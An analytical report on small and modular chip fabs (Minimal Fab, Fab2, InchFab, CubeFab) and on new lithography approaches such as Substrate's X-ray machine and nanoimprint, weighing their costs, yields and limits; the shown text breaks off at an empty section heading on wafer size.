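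The transistors in Hara's 2018 lecture work well. They pass at least ten million times more current when on than when off, and they switch nearly as sharply as physics allows at room temperature. But they are very large, with gates 10 µm long.

Integrated circuits came next. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) describes a working chip of about 1,000 transistors that the Japanese space agency made with AIST. The chip had two layers of aluminium wiring and included a 4-bit shift register, which passes four bits along a chain. A JAXA circuit designer ran the automated tools, which supports Hara's claim that people without fab experience can operate them. Small-volume production suits JAXA because a spacecraft may need only a handful of each chip. Yokogawa repeated the work for JAXA in its own laboratory in March 2021. All of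 the roughly 1,000 transistors worked, and the arithmetic circuit ran at any supply voltage from 1.7 V to 3 V.

In 2023 the developers published a design kit, the set of rules and models that lets outsiders design chips for a process. By September 2024 they had verified circuits of about 1,000 logic gates. A simple CMOS gate has four transistors, so these circuits could have around 4,000 transistors.

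Few yields have been published. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds energy and industrial research, reports 86% for micromechanical devices and 100% for p-type transistors. The 2024 abstracts describe the yield of logic circuits and amplifiers as practical but give no number. A good yield on single transistors is weak evidence of a good yield on large chips. If one transistor in 10,000 fails at random, about 90% of chips with 1,000 transistors will work, but practically no chip with a million will.

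The 40-hour figure comes from a test of how much wafers vary. Hongoh and Hara made five wafers one at a time, finishing each before starting the next, and took another five through each step together. The first group took 202 hours in total and the second 285. On-current varied by about 3.4% across a wafer in both groups. Average on-current varied more between wafers in the first group (3.1%) than in the second (2.2%), even though the second group took longer. They conclude that fast processing reduces variation, but their results fit at least as well with the explanation that wafers come out more alike when each tool handles them back to back. That would favour small batches over single wafers, though ten wafers are too few to settle the question.

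Particles are another weak point. In a drying test from the same session, the wafer with the longer drying time still had 43 particles of 0.15 µm or more, about 35 per cm². Many of them would not harm a transistor 10 µm long, but particles of this size would be much more likely to cause defects in a process with features a hundred times smaller.

### Who uses it

Most of the known work is prototyping and teaching. The 2024 seminar announcement lists micromechanical devices and experiments with gallium oxide and diamond, which are expensive or hard to get as large wafers, so Hara's small wafer is an advantage for them. Hundred Semiconductors (2024), a company founded in December 2022 to commercialise the technology, sells half-inch wafers, makes prototypes to order and runs a course in which trainees build a transistor in two days. AIST's Kyushu centre also uses its line to develop chip packaging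 and offers companies a free half-day lithography course for up to three people.

Published documents name at least four sites with Minimal Fab tools: AIST's laboratories in Tokyo and Kyushu, Yokogawa's laboratory, and one at the company Kyowa Dengyo. AIST's *ミニマルIoTデバイス実証ラボ* (2021) also lists two smaller firms, PMT and Logic Research, among the partners in its Kyushu prototyping network. There are probably other lines at customers' sites, but nothing suggests there are hundreds.

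NEDO says that lines with a single owner tend to stand idle and that costs must fall further before commercial use. It is therefore supporting shared centres, which customers can monitor remotely. Idle tools were one of Hara's main complaints about large fabs, and smaller fabs have not solved the problem. The shared centres also bring back part of the foundry model, in which orders from many customers fill one plant.

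Training may be the most important use of minimal fabs. Shen reports in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that the government has revived the half-inch technology for teaching. In a programme in Kumamoto, students design a circuit, AIST makes the transistors in Tokyo, and the students add the wiring at their college and test the result.

The Promotion Organization now wants to teach chipmaking with Minimal Fab tools carried by truck. GeekRadar's *Japan's mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes a container with three tools that coat, expose and develop a wafer in a demonstration of 15 to 20 minutes. It is due to be shown publicly for the first time at SEMICON Japan on 9–11 December 2026, and travelling courses should start around April 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *Japan puts chipmaking labs inside trucks with mobileFab*, presents the project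 as a response to a ten-year shortage of semiconductor engineers, and Amir (2026), in *Japan is packing chipmaking labs into trucks*, gives the shortfall as 43,000 workers. Large fabs also lack trained staff, so the Minimal Fab could help gigafabs as well, although it was meant to replace them for small orders.

### The forecast of half the market

According to *Nanoindustry*, the developers expected half-inch and 12-inch wafers to eventually split the market about equally. The goal in Hara's 2018 roadmap was ten lines mass-producing ten kinds of integrated circuit by fiscal 2023.

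None of this has happened. In September 2024, the developers said the technology had reached the prototype-fab stage. Demand was already uncertain in the year to March 2021, a decade after tool development began, when the Kyushu bureau of Japan's economy ministry was paying for a survey of market needs and sales channels.

One likely reason is that a small order doesn't need a small fab. Many customers can share a single large wafer and split its cost. In 2026, wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* advertised 1,000 custom dies for an early-bird price of $2,000 on a shared run of a 180 nm process. That process makes much finer features than the Minimal Fab does, and the order costs less than a thousandth of the price of a Minimal Fab line. The customer has to wait for a scheduled run and accept a standard process. The Minimal Fab still has an advantage when someone needs a chip within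 days or wants to try an unusual material, but those cases make up far less than half the market.

### The distance from AI processors

The mirror tool originally printed lines 1 µm wide, and PMT improved it to 0.5 µm in a project for Japan's Small and Medium Enterprise Agency. The first electron-beam writer had a resolution of about 0.35 µm, according to *セミコンジャパン2018出展のご案内* (2018), the Minimal Fab Promotion Organization's invitation to the SEMICON Japan trade fair. Hara has also spoken of a target of 100 nm.

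| | Minimal Fab | Leading-edge AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| Finest printed lines | 350–500 nm | about 13 nm |
| Transistors on the largest chip | a few thousand | tens of billions |
| Wiring layers | 2 | more than 10 |
| Process steps | 30 for a simple transistor | 500–1,500 |

A pattern with 350 nm lines takes up about 700 times the area of the same pattern with 13 nm lines. The published transistors are also much larger than the finest lines the tools can print, partly because of how they are doped. In the furnace, dopant atoms spread sideways under the gate, which makes a short transistor even shorter than designed. The new ion implanter should help, although its dose varies by 10–13%, more than the furnace's.

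AI chips are also getting further from what the Minimal Fab can make. According to a summary by Japan's economy ministry, TSMC's roadmap has further versions of its 2 nm and 1.4 nm process classes for AI customers in 2028 and 2029. A finer exposure tool alone would not let the Minimal Fab make processors of this kind, because the largest AI dies are several times bigger than its whole wafer.

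## Companies now building small or modular fabs

The Minimal Fab shrinks the wafer, the tools and the building. Three American companies have narrower aims. Fab2 wants to mass-produce small fabs and every tool inside them. InchFab builds compact tools for a wafer size that customers can buy easily. Nanotronics uses ordinary wafers and plans to ship the cleanroom in prefabricated pieces.

### Fab2 and its "fab fab"

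Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded Atomic Semi in 2022 with the processor designer Jim Keller. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that by July 2026 the company had renamed itself Fab2 and moved its operations to Texas. The new name refers to its plan for a "fab fab", a factory that builds small fabs.

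Fab2 designs and builds its own pumps, valves, gas lines, vacuum chambers and lithography machines. It assembles these into tools and the tools into a fab, and eventually wants to produce whole fabs in series. A customer would draw a circuit in Studio, the company's browser-based design program, and have a prototype within hours. An electron beam writes the pattern directly from the design file onto a piece much smaller than a normal wafer, so nobody has to wait for a photomask. The beam is slow, which limits the method to prototypes and small runs for now.

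Making everything in-house means Fab2 doesn't have to wait for ASML's scanners. If the machines work, the number of fabs it can build will depend on its own factory rather than on other suppliers. But this is a huge amount of engineering for a small company. The Minimal Fab's tools took about 140 organisations more than a decade, while Fab2 has had four years and about 100 people. Its tools may need to do less, since a prototype line can tolerate machines that are slow or need frequent adjustment, but a fab sold to a customer has to run without its inventors on site.

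The finest features linked to Fab2 are about 300 nm, and Zeloof printed them in the garage before the company existed. As with the Minimal Fab, a good transistor may have to be much larger than the finest line. The garage work therefore shows that Zeloof can build a great deal with very little equipment, but it is much weaker evidence of what a mass-produced fab would do.

Fab2 raised a reported $15 million in 2023 at a valuation of about $100 million. The OpenAI Startup Fund led the round, and Naval Ravikant, Nat Friedman and Fred Ehrsam also invested. Built In's *Fab2*, a profile on a jobs site, listed 105 employees in August 2026, compared with about 84 in another company database in May. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, staff alone cost nearly $16 million annually, so Fab2 has probably raised more money since 2023 or will need to soon.

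### The dispute over Fab2's Texas sites

Fab2 says it has a 120,000-square-foot (11,100 m²) headquarters in Austin for research and production. It also lists 30,000 square feet (2,800 m²) for the fab fab in Lockhart, about 30 miles south of Austin, and its original 25,000 square feet (2,300 m²) in San Francisco.

In summer 2026 the *Austin American-Statesman* compared the Texas claims with public records and found little to support them. The Taiwanese news service Sun Media summarised the report on 1 August. State filings showed a $3.9 million conversion of warehouse space near East Stassney Lane in Austin, with about 6,000 square feet due for completion in August and another 7,555 in February 2027. The combined space is 11% of the area Zeloof announced on social media in April. Carlos Soto, a spokesman for Austin's economic development office, said the city knew nothing about such a facility.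 Holly Malish, who directs Lockhart's economic development corporation, said Fab2 had no plant in the town and had never contacted her office.

The first filing is public, on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). It describes a project called "Atomic Semi 1.0", which would turn 6,000 square feet of offices into research space between June and the end of August for $1.5 million. These figures match the newspaper's, but the filing covers only the area under renovation and doesn't give the size of the building or the terms of the lease. Fab2 may well have rented all 120,000 square feet, but the recorded work would prepare only a small part of it for use.

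Lockhart is harder to explain. A startup can rent an existing building without telling the local development office, so Malish might not have known if Fab2 had done so. In August, Built In still listed Lockhart as a Fab2 site and advertised a job there. But companies usually supply the details in such profiles, and they can advertise jobs long before a factory exists. Sun Media's account contains no reply from Fab2. Until someone outside the company describes the Lockhart site, it is safer to treat the fab fab as a plan.

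### InchFab

InchFab came out of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to SEMI's *Inchfab Inc* (2022), the founders wanted to serve makers of unusual devices whose materials and processes don't fit standard production lines. Many of these devices are micromechanical sensors, which sell in small numbers and often need their own process.

InchFab changed its wafer size twice. TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which Mitchell Hsing, the company's co-founder and chief executive, gave the reasons. InchFab began with one-inch wafers because they are about the size of the area that standard lithography exposes at once. But one-inch wafers are hard to buy, and someone had to cut them by hand from larger ones. The company moved to two inches and then settled on four (100 mm). A four-inch wafer has 64 times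 the area of a Minimal Fab wafer and a ninth of the area of a 300 mm wafer.

Shrinking a chipmaking tool makes some things harder and others easier. Many etching and deposition tools use a plasma, a gas of charged particles, inside a vacuum chamber. Halving every dimension of the chamber doubles the area of its walls relative to its volume, so the walls have more effect on the plasma. Hsing said that the sheath, a thin layer at the plasma's edge, protects the walls from damage. Regulating the gas gets easier because the pumps, valves and gas controllers have a smaller volume to handle.

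*Inchfab*, a 2020 poster by Hsing and Gould on work funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, reports measurements from InchFab's tools. One tool is a deep etcher that alternates between cutting into the silicon and coating the walls of the hole to protect them. It removes about 6 µm a minute, so a trench 100 µm deep would take about 17 minutes, and it can make trenches more than ten times as deep as they are wide. The etch rate varied by less than 2%, and the tool etched silicon at least 75 times as fast as the resist protecting the rest of the surface. Another tool deposited insulating films with less than 3% variation. These are good results for sensors, which often need deep, accurate shapes more than very fine lines, but they do not show how small a transistor InchFab can make or how many finished devices work.

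#### What an InchFab line costs

The poster priced a complete set of two-inch tools at under $1 million. Creative Destruction Lab's *Inchfab*, a profile from a startup programme, describes the tools as 12 times smaller and 1,000 times cheaper than conventional ones. The ABM guide puts an ordinary tool at $10–20 million or more. At a thousandth of that range, each tool would cost $10,000–20,000 and a set of 20 would cost $200,000–400,000, which fits the 2020 price.

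Today's prices are much higher. SEMI's *How Democratizing Fab Enables Rapid Innovation*, Hsing's own summary of a talk, gives $5–10 million for a full line in about 100 m², and TechRadar gives $5–15 million. The price has risen at least fivefold while wafer area has grown fourfold, although a full line today may include equipment that the 2020 set left out. Even so, the old ratio of 1,000 is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay today.

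An InchFab line costs about as much as the 1.2-billion-yen Minimal Fab system, but its wafers are far larger. If the price of a $10 million line is spread over five years, the equipment costs about $1,700 per wafer, or $21 per cm², at 100 wafers a month. At 500 a month, it costs $330 per wafer, or about $4 per cm². Both outputs are hypothetical, and wages and materials would add to the cost, but the difference shows why Hsing thinks wafer size matters less than keeping the line busy. He says InchFab can often match the prices of an 8-inch foundry.

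That is believable for a customer who needs a few dozen wafers and a special process, because a larger foundry would have to interrupt other work to develop the process. It is less convincing for a university or small company that buys its own line. NEDO found that Minimal Fab lines with a single owner tend to stand idle, and a four-inch line would need even more designs to fill it. InchFab's foundry service partly avoids this problem by combining orders from several customers.

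#### Customers and delivery

The foundry service is an important difference from Japan's approach. In *Prototype Lab for ECE Department*, a reply to a November 2025 question about a prototype line on a mailing list for university laboratories, Trevino (2025) recommended InchFab as a similar idea to the Minimal Fab, applied to foundry work. Trevino directs Columbia University's nanofabrication laboratories, so this is a useful outside opinion, though brief. InchFab's customers work in medicine, aerospace, defence, photonics and sensing, and its materials include silicon carbide, gallium nitride, diamond and glass.

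InchFab began selling complete fabs in 2025, according to ISES's *InchFab*. ISIG's *Mitchell Hsing, Ph.D* advertises delivery in as little as six months, along with ready-made processes and training courses. Installation and test runs would add time, but the process is still far quicker than building a conventional fab. Hsing also promotes the lines to countries that want to train engineers before they have a large fab. The venture capital firm Draper lists InchFab among its investments, but the amount is not public.

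Of the three companies, InchFab has the best evidence of a working business. It already sells processed wafers, which customers can check without relying on forecasts about small fabs.

### Nanotronics' CubeFab

Nanotronics is a New York company that makes inspection tools and factory software. Varanasi (2025) reports in *The CEO building the 'Ikea of factories' wants to democratize semiconductor production* that the company's chief executive, Matthew Putman, wants regions without a chip industry to be able to make what they need. His solution is the CubeFab, a group of up to four small fabs.

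Most of the published figures date from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes each fab as having two cleanrooms of 172 m². The cleanrooms' coated aluminium parts resist static electricity and fit on a flatbed truck or in a 40-foot shipping container. A central cube holds shared services and the computers that run the AI software. A news report quoted on Slashdot says that a site could start with one fab on one acre and grow to four fabs on six acres, and that each fab would take less than a year to build.

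The cleanrooms are small even for a simple process. Exyte's large fab has 2,000 tools in 40,000 m² of cleanroom, or 20 m² per tool. At that density, the 344 m² in one CubeFab would hold about 17 tools. That may be enough for a device with few layers, but a leading-edge processor needs more kinds of tool than would fit.

One fab would draw 2.7 megawatts and four together would draw 8.7, about a fifth less than four separate fabs. (Tom's Hardware gives the figures as megawatts "a day", but they only make sense as continuous power.) One fab running all year would use about 24 gigawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware points out that not every site can supply this much power, although Putman says the factory could be built in 80% of the world.

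Nanotronics has priced the AI software at $400,000 to $3 million, depending on the number of sensors and the amount of data. No comparable price is available for a whole CubeFab. On its CubeFabs website, the company says only that modular plants have made chip factories much cheaper.

#### Power devices in gallium oxide

CubeFab's intended products, gallium oxide power devices, suit a small plant. A power device is a switch that controls electricity, such as in an electric car or a data centre's power supply. It must block a high voltage when off and waste little energy when on. Gallium oxide can withstand a much stronger electric field than silicon, so a thinner layer, which has less resistance, can block the same voltage. A switch that carries a large current also needs a certain area, however finely the fab can print, so its maker gains little from EUV.

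The difficulty is that the material tends to form defects as it grows. Nanotronics hopes to control these defects with software. One program examines wafers between steps and classifies their defects, and another reads the sensors on the tools and adjusts the process. If this works, the plant would need fewer engineers, which would help in places that have never had a fab. But the software can only correct faults that the sensors detect and the tools can fix, and a new plant has little data of its own for the software to learn from.

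Prefabrication shortens the time needed to build the cleanroom and its services but does little to speed up tool installation or process qualification. A timeline of "under a year" is therefore plausible for the structure but optimistic for the time from order to saleable chips, especially with a material that few factories have made in volume.

In 2023 Nanotronics hoped to start building a prototype in New York or Kuwait by the end of the year. Three years later, its website describes the design and software but doesn't identify any CubeFab in operation or give output figures. Nanotronics has experience in inspection, but it has not publicly shown that the whole plant works.

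### How the three compare

| | Fab2 | InchFab | CubeFab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest feature shown | About 300 nm, in Zeloof's garage | No line width given | No line width given |
| Wafer size | Pieces much smaller than a wafer | 100 mm | Ordinary wafers, size not given |
| Output | Not given; aims for prototypes in hours | Not given; test wafers in days or weeks | Not given |
| Order to operation | No delivery time given | 6 months or more for delivery, plus setting up | Under a year to build, according to a 2023 plan |
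| Price of a line | Not given | $5–15 million | Software $0.4–3 million; whole fab not given |
| Main products | Prototypes and small runs | Sensors, special devices, training | Power devices |
| Position in December 2026 | Developing tools; Austin building work due to finish in February 2027 | Selling wafers and complete lines | No operating site named |

None of the three companies gives its wafer starts per month, so we cannot work out how many of these fabs would match the output of a conventional one, even for simple chips.

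None of the three is aiming to make AI processors. Tom's Hardware rules out processors for CubeFab, and Hsing calls lithography InchFab's main limitation. Fab2 has the most room to improve, because electron beams can draw much finer lines than Zeloof's 300 nm, but it is selling quick prototypes rather than volume production. CubeFab's closest link to AI is that its switches could go into the power supplies of data centres that run on TSMC chips.

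## New lithography machines as another route to cheaper fabs

The companies building small fabs avoid EUV by making simpler chips. Other companies want to replace the EUV scanner, or at least its light source. A cheaper machine could make a smaller fab economical, and one that needed none of ASML's parts would add to the world's supply of scanners. Some of the new designs would offer only one of these benefits.

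### Why EUV machines are expensive and scarce

Most of the difficulty comes from the light. No ordinary lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML's machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber and hits each one with a powerful laser. The tin becomes a plasma that glows at the right wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to keep it in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light at best. After 11 reflections, the share that remains is

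0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%

The source therefore has to produce about 50 times as much light as the wafer receives. The mechanics are hard too. In ASML's high-NA machines, which collect light over a wider angle to print finer lines, the photomask accelerates at about 32 times the acceleration due to gravity, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*.

ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, and neither has a ready substitute, so ASML can't raise output just by enlarging its own assembly halls. At 20 EUV layers per wafer, the 48 systems it sold in 2025 can support about 280,000 wafer starts per month, enough for fewer than three gigafabs. Some of those systems go to memory makers.

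EUV scanners account for a fairly small share of a fab's cost. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* gives a price of about $235 million for a standard EUV scanner and $380 million for a high-NA one. The nine standard scanners in a fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month would cost $2.1 billion, under 8% of IBS's $28 billion figure for a 2 nm fab. With 30 EUV layers, the fab would need 13 scanners, and their share would rise to 11%.

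The indirect cost is probably larger. When lines are too close together to print in one exposure, the fab has to use multipatterning, which means splitting the pattern between exposures or building up extra lines with additional deposition and etching. TSMC already does this for its tightest wiring, which has a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 23 nm. A machine that could print such lines in a single exposure would eliminate the extra steps and some of the tools they require.

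### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, a San Francisco company led by James Proud, is making the most ambitious attempt. When it launched publicly in October 2025, it had raised just over $100 million from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and was valued at about $1 billion. It plans to keep its machines for its own American fabs and sell finished wafers.

#### How an accelerator makes X-rays

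Substrate has published few details, but the general principle is well known. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons wiggle, and the wiggling electrons emit light. Its wavelength is

λ = (p / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where p is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest (0.511 MeV), and K measures the strength of the magnets. If p is 2 cm and K is 1, light of 13.5 nm needs electrons of about 540 MeV and light of 4 nm needs about 1,000 MeV. A conventional accelerator adds perhaps 20 to 30 MeV per metre, so the 4 nm source would need more than 30 m of accelerator before the magnets even begin.

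Substrate hasn't disclosed its wavelength, although Tom's Hardware thinks it is probably between 1 and 10 nm. The size of the source is also unclear. heise online understood that the accelerator sits inside the lithography machine, but *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), describes light sources on the scale of entire fabs. The difference matters for small fabs because a source that big would have to serve many machines to pay for itself.

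#### Half a century of X-ray lithography

In *The Chip Insider* (2025), Hutcheson recalls that his father printed lines 1 µm wide with X-rays in the early 1960s. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with the method in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. X-ray lithography never reached mass production, because X-rays are hard to focus and a bright, steady source required a huge accelerator. Lithography at longer wavelengths also kept improving, so chipmakers had little reason to solve these problems.

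EUV began as soft X-ray lithography and was renamed partly to make it easier to sell to managers. Hutcheson, who began working on it in 1988, says it took 29 years to displace the older scanners in leading fabs. X-ray lithography has therefore worked in the laboratory for a long time, so another laboratory success is only modest evidence that it will work in a factory.

#### What Substrate has shown

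Substrate published images of lines 12 nm wide and gave SemiAnalysis several other measurements. The table compares these results with those from ASML's machines. The high-NA results come from the Belgian research centre imec, as Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* reported.

| | Substrate, October 2025 | ASML's EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
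| Line pitch in one exposure | 36 nm | 26–28 nm; 20 nm with high-NA |
| Gap between the ends of two lines | 13 nm | about 25 nm; 13 nm with high-NA |
| Overlay (alignment error between layers) | 1.6 nm or less | about 0.9 nm |
| Variation in line width across a wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm |
| Wafers an hour | Not given | 175–220 |

The 12 nm lines had 24 nm gaps between them, for a pitch of 36 nm. That is much coarser than the 23 nm pitch of TSMC's wiring, though the image may not have been a test of minimum pitch. The short gaps between line ends are more impressive and match what imec achieved with a high-NA machine. The 1.6 nm overlay needs to improve, because Patel and colleagues use the rule of thumb that overlay should be about a tenth of the feature size, or 1.0 to 1.2 nm here. It is unclear whether the 1.6 nm applies to one machine or across several. A volume fab needs accurate overlay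 across machines so that a wafer can go to whichever one is free. The 0.25 nm figure for line width is so small that fabs would normally struggle to measure it.

People outside Substrate told SemiAnalysis and Hutcheson that the company's technology is real. SemiAnalysis had worked with Substrate since 2022, but the analysts who wrote the technical assessment had no access to Substrate's confidential information. The machine can probably print fine patterns, but nobody has shown how fast it prints them or how many of the resulting chips work.

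#### Shot noise, blur and damage

At the same dose of energy, X-rays produce more random variation in exposure than EUV. A photon's energy in electronvolts (eV) is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, which gives 92 eV for EUV and 310 eV at 4 nm. The dose therefore contains fewer photons at 4 nm, and because photons arrive at random, the number reaching each spot varies proportionally more.

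If the dose is 50 mJ/cm² and the resist absorbs a fifth of the light (both are assumptions), a contact 12 nm square absorbs about 980 photons on average with EUV and 290 at a wavelength of 4 nm. The typical fluctuation is the square root of that number, or 3.2% for EUV and 5.9% at 4 nm. A large die has billions of contacts, and about one in a billion will be six standard deviations below average, which means 19% too little light with EUV and 35% too little at 4 nm. Some of these contacts may fail to open. Substrate could match EUV's noise level with 3.4 times the dose, but it would need a brighter source or a slower machine.

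Blur also limits the resolution. When the resist absorbs an X-ray photon, it releases an energetic electron, which knocks other electrons loose as it travels. These electrons cause most of the chemical change, so the printed feature spreads beyond the spot where the photon landed. Higher photon energies widen the spread, which cancels part of the benefit of a shorter wavelength.

X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the transistors underneath, particularly the thin insulator under the gate. This especially concerns Substrate because it wants to print every layer with X-rays, including dozens of wiring layers above finished transistors. Strong heat would repair some of the damage, but it would also ruin the metal wiring.

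Tom's Hardware adds that Substrate needs a new resist, photomasks that withstand X-rays, and mirrors that no company yet mass-produces. Substrate's public description doesn't mention a mask. If the company's machine draws patterns directly on the wafer, speed will be an even greater problem.

#### The $10,000 wafer

Substrate says that a leading-edge wafer will cost $100,000 by 2030 if current trends continue, and that its own wafers will cost about $10,000. The tenfold saving is relative to that $100,000 forecast. PhoneArena puts the price of a 2 nm wafer today at about $30,000, so Substrate's target is about a third of the current price.

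Patel and colleagues modelled the effect of cheaper lithography on a 5 nm-class process. Under the most favourable assumptions, it cut the cost by 25%, and they expect a similar result at 2 nm. That would reduce a $30,000 wafer to $22,500, which Substrate would still have to cut by more than half. Some of the $30,000 is TSMC's profit, which a newcomer could give up, but any foundry with patient investors could do the same without using X-rays.

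A 25% saving would still be a large advantage, but it would only reduce the cost of a $28 billion fab to $21 billion. TBPN Digest's *Substrate emerges from stealth with $100M* (2025) reports that Proud wants to build a fab for well under $10 billion. At IBS's rate of $560 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, $10 billion buys about 18,000 wafer starts per month. Substrate could therefore meet Proud's target by building a small fab, without making capacity cheaper.

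#### Timing and progress in 2026

Substrate hopes to have its first chips in 2028. The best case Patel and colleagues could see was late 2029, allowing two years to develop the process, one for customers to design chips and one to ramp up production. Hutcheson thought the next opening for a new lithography method was 2030, and that early production machines would have to be shipping already. EUV took 12 years to go from a demonstration machine in 2006 to mass production in 2018. At that pace, Substrate would reach volume production in 2037.

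The news from 2026 is mostly about software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Substrate used the AI coding agent of that name to make its lithography simulations several times faster. These simulations predict how a pattern will distort so that engineers can correct it in advance. The speedup should help development, but it doesn't show how well the machine performs. Simplify's *Substrate*, a profile on a jobs site, reports that the company has its own 300 mm machine that prints a 24 nm pitch in one exposure. That would be a big improvement on 36 nm and nearly enough for TSMC's tightest wiring, but a jobs site is weak evidence. The profile also reports that Substrate has no revenue and no named customers.

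The effect of Substrate's machine on fab size depends mainly on its light source. Patel and colleagues suggest a price of about $40 million per machine. Spread over five years at 1,000 wafer starts per month, that is $670 a wafer, compared with $3,900 for a standard EUV scanner. The advantage disappears if the machine needs an accelerator the size of a fab. Substrate would not have to wait for ASML, so any chips it produced would add to total supply. But other chipmakers would not get the machines, because Substrate doesn't intend to sell them.

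### Accelerators as light sources for EUV

xLight, a Californian company chaired by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to keep ASML's scanner and replace only the tin source. Its free-electron laser uses the same wiggling electrons, but the electrons bunch together and emit in step, which makes the light far more intense. The laser would stand outside the fab and send light to many scanners at once. Converge Digest's *xLight lands 150m CHIPS award for EUV laser* puts the number at up to 16, and SemiAnalysis at up to 20.

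This design favours gigafabs. At 5,800 wafer starts a month each, 16 scanners support about 93,000 and 20 support 116,000. The operator of a fab with one scanner would have to pay for nearly the whole laser. Even the operator of a large fab would probably want a second laser, because a fault in the only one would stop every EUV scanner on the site.

xLight could do more for supply. A brighter source shortens each exposure, so a scanner can process more wafers. If the gain were 20%, ASML's 48 machines would do the work of 58, and upgrades to scanners already in fabs could add much more. But Patel and colleagues expect the speed of the wafer stage and the heating of the mirrors to limit the gain. ASML would also have to cooperate, and every new scanner would still need Zeiss mirrors. xLight says it could eventually reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. That would require a new scanner, since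 today's mirrors only work close to 13.5 nm.

The American government is funding a test of the idea. In June, NIST (2026) announced a final award of $150 million to xLight for a prototype in Albany, New York. *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reported that xLight was in talks later that month to raise another $350 million. The government award is larger than all the funding Substrate has announced, and it covers only a light source, not a scanner or a fab.

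Inversion Semiconductor wants to make the accelerator much smaller. A short, intense laser pulse travels through a plasma and leaves a wave that can give electrons hundreds of times more energy per metre than a conventional accelerator, so they reach 540 MeV in centimetres instead of about 20 m. A source of that size could serve a single scanner, which would suit a small fab far better than xLight's laser. The difficulty is average power, because most lasers strong enough to do this fire only a few times a second, while ASML's source fires tens of thousands of times. Li (2026), in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*, reports that the company expects shorter wavelengths and higher throughput than EUV. To reach that throughput, Inversion will need a laser that fires far more often.

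### Moulds and atom beams

Nanoimprint lithography machines are much simpler than EUV machines and don't need their light source or mirrors. They press a quartz mould into liquid resist, harden the resist and lift the mould away. According to Lapedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, the Japanese company Canon sells machines that print features of 15 nm or less. This resolution is close to that of EUV.

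Nanoimprint's weakness is overlay, because a solid mould has to touch the wafer and line up with the layers below to within a nanometre or two, even though both can bend slightly. Contact also causes defects, since a particle stuck to the mould can spoil every chip it prints. Lapedus says that chipmakers use nanoimprint mainly for niche products. Memory chips are a natural candidate because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones, but a large AI processor tolerates far fewer defects.

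The Chinese company Prinano is working on aligning the mould with the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool* describes a mechanism that adjusts the mould to the curve of the wafer, which should reduce distortion. In June 2026 Prinano said it had made photonic chips, which carry signals as light, on 8-inch wafers at 90% lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips usually have fewer critical layers than processors, so misalignment between layers causes less trouble.

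Nanoimprint has the best chance of these methods of making small fabs cheaper in the next few years, because the machines already exist and don't need a very large light source. It also doesn't depend on ASML's suppliers. Nanoimprint won't produce many AI processors until its overlay improves and it produces fewer defects, but it could take over simpler products and free some conventional scanners.

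Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company that grew out of research at the University of Bergen, wants to print chip patterns with helium atoms. A moving atom has a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by its momentum. For helium at room temperature, that is about 0.06 nm, over 200 times shorter than EUV, so diffraction hardly limits how fine the pattern can be. The atoms carry about 20 eV of stored energy, which they release when they hit the resist. They can't penetrate to the transistors below, and they should cause less blur than EUV's 92 eV photons.

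Atoms can't pass through a solid plate either, so the mask has to be a thin membrane with holes arranged so that the atom waves combine into the right pattern on the wafer. The beams are also faint, which makes exposure slow. If Lace can make them much brighter, the machine could be small enough for a small fab and would need none of ASML's mirrors. The physics is attractive, but the method is further from production than nanoimprint.

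### The rest of the fab

Hutcheson described Substrate's achievement as "part of a process step among thousands", and the same is true of every other machine in this section. A sharper pattern doesn't help an etching tool cut a trench ten times as deep as it is wide, and it doesn't correct the distortion that hot process steps cause in the wafer. Fabs may keep some multipatterning after they stop needing it for resolution, because carefully controlled films can give smoother lines than a direct exposure.

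The other tools also limit how small an economical fab can be. Suppose again that a leading-edge line needs 200 kinds of tool, and that each costs $10 million, the bottom of the usual range. One of each would cost $2 billion. Even if the lithography machine were free, spreading that cost over five years at 1,000 wafer starts per month would add about $33,000 to each wafer, more than the current price of a finished 2 nm wafer.

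## What wafer-size changes and the abandoned 450 mm wafer show about scale

Chipmakers can also get more chips from each tool by using larger wafers. Since the 1960s they have gone from wafers an inch across or less to the 300 mm standard, and each recent increase made chips cheaper to produce. Intel, Samsung and TSMC then tried to move to 450 mm but failed. The reasons are relevant to companies building small fabs, because most of these companies are moving to smaller wafers.

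### Why a larger wafer costs less per chip

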